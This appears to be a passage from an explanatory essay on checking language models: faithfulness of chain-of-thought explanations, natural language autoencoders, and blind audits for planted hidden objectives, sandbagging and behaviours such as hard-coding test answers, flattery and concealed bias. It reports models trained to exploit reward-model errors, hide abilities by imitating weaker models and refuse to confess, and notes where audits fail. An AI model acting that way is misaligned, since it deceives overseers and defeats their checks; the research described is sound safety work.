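Reading a model's own explanation takes much less work. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers (a *chain of thought*) or explain its answer afterward. In both cases, the same system produces the answer and the explanation, and the explanation may leave out the reasons the model was right or wrong.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that these self-explanations are highly plausible but may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. They cite two 2026 studies, one by Palta and colleagues and one by Fan and colleagues, which show that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong. This fits the earlier finding that users got worse at spotting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing.

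One cause may be that developers train language models to be coherent and helpful, and the models also tend to agree with the user. Unlike a heatmap, which is the same for every viewer, a written explanation can change with the question. If a physician asks whether a model took the patient's breathing rate into account, the question may lead the model to mention breathing rate, and her expectation would then have shaped the evidence before she judged it.

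Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticise how researchers measure plausibility. Ratings depend on who gives them, since a layperson may be impressed by technical terms in a medical explanation that a doctor would recognise as nonsense. Comparing the model's explanation with a single human one is misleading when people give different reasons, as they do when deciding whether a comment is hate speech.

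*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses over 5,000 pairs of pictures, each pair differing in one object, to test whether written reasons are faithful. For example, an image editor removed a backpack and filled in the background. The researchers asked eight models the same question about both pictures, measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed, and checked whether either explanation mentioned the object. In a manual check of 141 examples, about 88% of the edits and their descriptions were correct.

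The explanations did not reliably match the measured effects. Some left out the object although removing it changed the probabilities a lot, and others mentioned it although it hardly mattered. Explanations that the models wrote after answering matched the effects better than chains of thought written beforehand, which is surprising if one thinks of a chain of thought as the reasoning that produces the answer.

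The choice of score matters here. A simple version counts a failure only if removing the object changes the answer and neither explanation mentions it. If Δ is 1 when the answer changes, and *M* is 1 when an explanation mentions the object, the score over *N* pairs is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i\,(1 - M_i)$$

If the answer changes in only 5% of the pairs, a model that never mentions the object still scores 95%. This score was often close to its maximum, so the researchers also calculated the correlation between the size of the effect and whether the model mentioned the object.

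Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests suit language models. Removing a comma can change an answer, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. Models have also predicted whether a text is positive or negative after researchers removed every word that expressed a feeling. Adding controls is a better response to these problems than giving up the tests. A reviewer can repeat each question and compare the effect of removing a feature with the effect of a change that shouldn't matter. The researchers who removed objects made this comparison by also running pictures through the editor without removing anything, and found that the real removals had larger effects.

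### Turning a network's activity into sentences

A recent method produces written descriptions from the network's activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One turns a layer's activity *h* into a short English description. The other reads only the description and tries to recover the activity, with the result *ĥ*. The quality score compares the error with that of always guessing the average activity *h̄*:

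$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and Šekrst and Geld give scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. They also explain that both models start by learning from summaries Claude wrote of the preceding text, and that a penalty keeps the descriptions close to that style. This training is part of why the descriptions are so readable and sound sensible.

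Šekrst and Geld argue that the score tests whether a description identifies the activity, not whether it explains what the activity does. In their example, the first part of a description lists words on which the activity occurs, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part is the claim that the model is choosing to put bad news gently. The list may be enough to recover the activity. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would fall only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction, so a false explanation could score as well as a true one.

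The developers' results partly support this. Deleting a single true claim about the text from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was noisy, and the share of invented details did not fall during training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, reports that the descriptions became more informative, which is compatible with these results. Outside researchers also struggle to judge the descriptions. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* calls a description implausible rather than false if, for instance, it mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, because nobody can rule out that the description is true of the underlying computation.

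Šekrst and Geld therefore want a check that could refute the description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already run some. In one, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed this word to "mouse", calculated how the recovered activity changed, and added the difference to the model's real activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half of the time. In another, they edited a description so that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded, and the model's outputs changed too. Šekrst and Geld accept that the second result links the activity to the model's choice, but they think the activity could still be a belief, a representation of the instructions or something else.

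Their strongest example concerns whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned tests less when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This would happen if the activity represented being tested, but also if it only responded to artificial wording. A reviewer could try to separate the two with naturally worded prompts that openly announce a test, and with oddly worded requests from real users. If the activity changed with the wording but not with the announcement, the description would be wrong. Šekrst and Geld are right that a deployed model has no record of its beliefs or hidden aims to check a description against, but reviewers can still show that a description is wrong by testing its predictions.

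### Searching for an objective nobody has named

All the tests so far start from a feature, an object or a description that someone has picked out. In 2025, Samuel Marks and a different group of colleagues set a harder task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted an objective in a language model and asked four teams of auditors to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them the objective.

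The objective came from how developers train language models. During training, a *reward model* scores the language model's answers, and it makes errors. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) explains that the researchers trained their language model with a reward model that it could exploit. The language model learned to write whatever the reward model wrongly scored higher, and further training taught it to conceal this.

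Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, which let them study its internal activity. All three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams used features from sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, and searches of the training data. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference. The training data were probably important, since Šekrst and Geld report that auditors with earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, had not found the cause without that data. An automated auditor with a natural language autoencoder later found it without the data.

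This is the best evidence so far that people can find a fault in a language model without a hint about what it is. But the teams did much more than judge whether a list of features looked sensible. They could follow up a suspicious feature by questioning the model or searching its training texts. They also knew they were taking part in an exercise, which gave them more reason to suspect a fault than an ordinary reviewer has.

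In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless models to the task, which the first audit lacked. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is. One team trained some models to do worse than they could on certain tests and gave harmless models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 working hours trying to tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones, and another 80 after getting permission to train the models further.

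The second team could not reliably tell which models were hiding abilities. The odd habits made harmless models look suspicious, and some models that did hide their abilities looked normal because they had learned to imitate a weaker model. The most useful evidence came from changing the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability every time, although it sometimes improved harmless models too. After the exercise, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders and found them promising. But by then they knew which models were hiding abilities, and they warn that this is not strong evidence that the team could have won.

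### When another model does the reviewing

A language model acting as the auditor can repeat a blind audit of the same model because each run starts without any memory of the last one, whereas a human team can't repeat it after learning the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used this to test auditing tools on a much larger scale. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model about a thousand times the size of Pythia-70M. The behaviours included flattering the user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, then used two ways of teaching the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

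The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, usually with the help of one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess to be correct. With 13 sets of tools and 16 runs for each, this comes to 11,648 audits, far more than human teams could do. These are some of the success rates:

| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
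|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many document openings, written by a helper model, for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Messages that the audited model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Reports of 50 conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers after researchers pushed the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. With some models that were sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the auditor's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Features about regulation and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. But several other tools raised success on the same models to 14 or 15 runs in 16.

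The auditor sometimes had the right evidence and still missed the fault. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. The autoencoder found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The reports described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery, a more familiar fault. The data scientists who explained away a peak at age 38 made a similar mistake.

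Using a model as the reviewer can remove the limit on how much gets read, but expectations can still affect the review. When the auditor had reports from the other program, it questioned the audited model only about a third as often. In half of the runs that used the reports, it tested ideas from them, such as that the audited model had a self-preservation goal, which almost never came up without the reports. None of the audited models had been trained to have that goal.

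Expectations can also shape the evidence before the auditor sees it. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model check the autoencoder's features at each word, and kept only the words where the features shared a theme. Treating the rest as noise was reasonable, but a strange behaviour might show up as features that don't seem to belong together, and this filter would remove that evidence.

Repeating an audit helps if the auditor misses a fault by chance, but it helps less if every run starts with the same ideas about what misbehaviour looks like. If only one run in 16 succeeds, someone still has to pick the correct guess out of 160. All 56 models had a planted fault, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would report a fault in a sound model. Such false alarms were a serious problem in the sandbagging exercise. Using models from different developers as auditor and judge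 might reduce shared errors, though their training data includes much of the same human writing.

The results also depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Tools that worked well on models trained with documents describing the behaviour often failed on models trained with examples of it. The hardest models to audit had been trained on examples and then penalised for confessing. On these models, the auditor succeeded less often with 9 of the 12 tools than with ordinary chat, and no tool raised the auditor's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.
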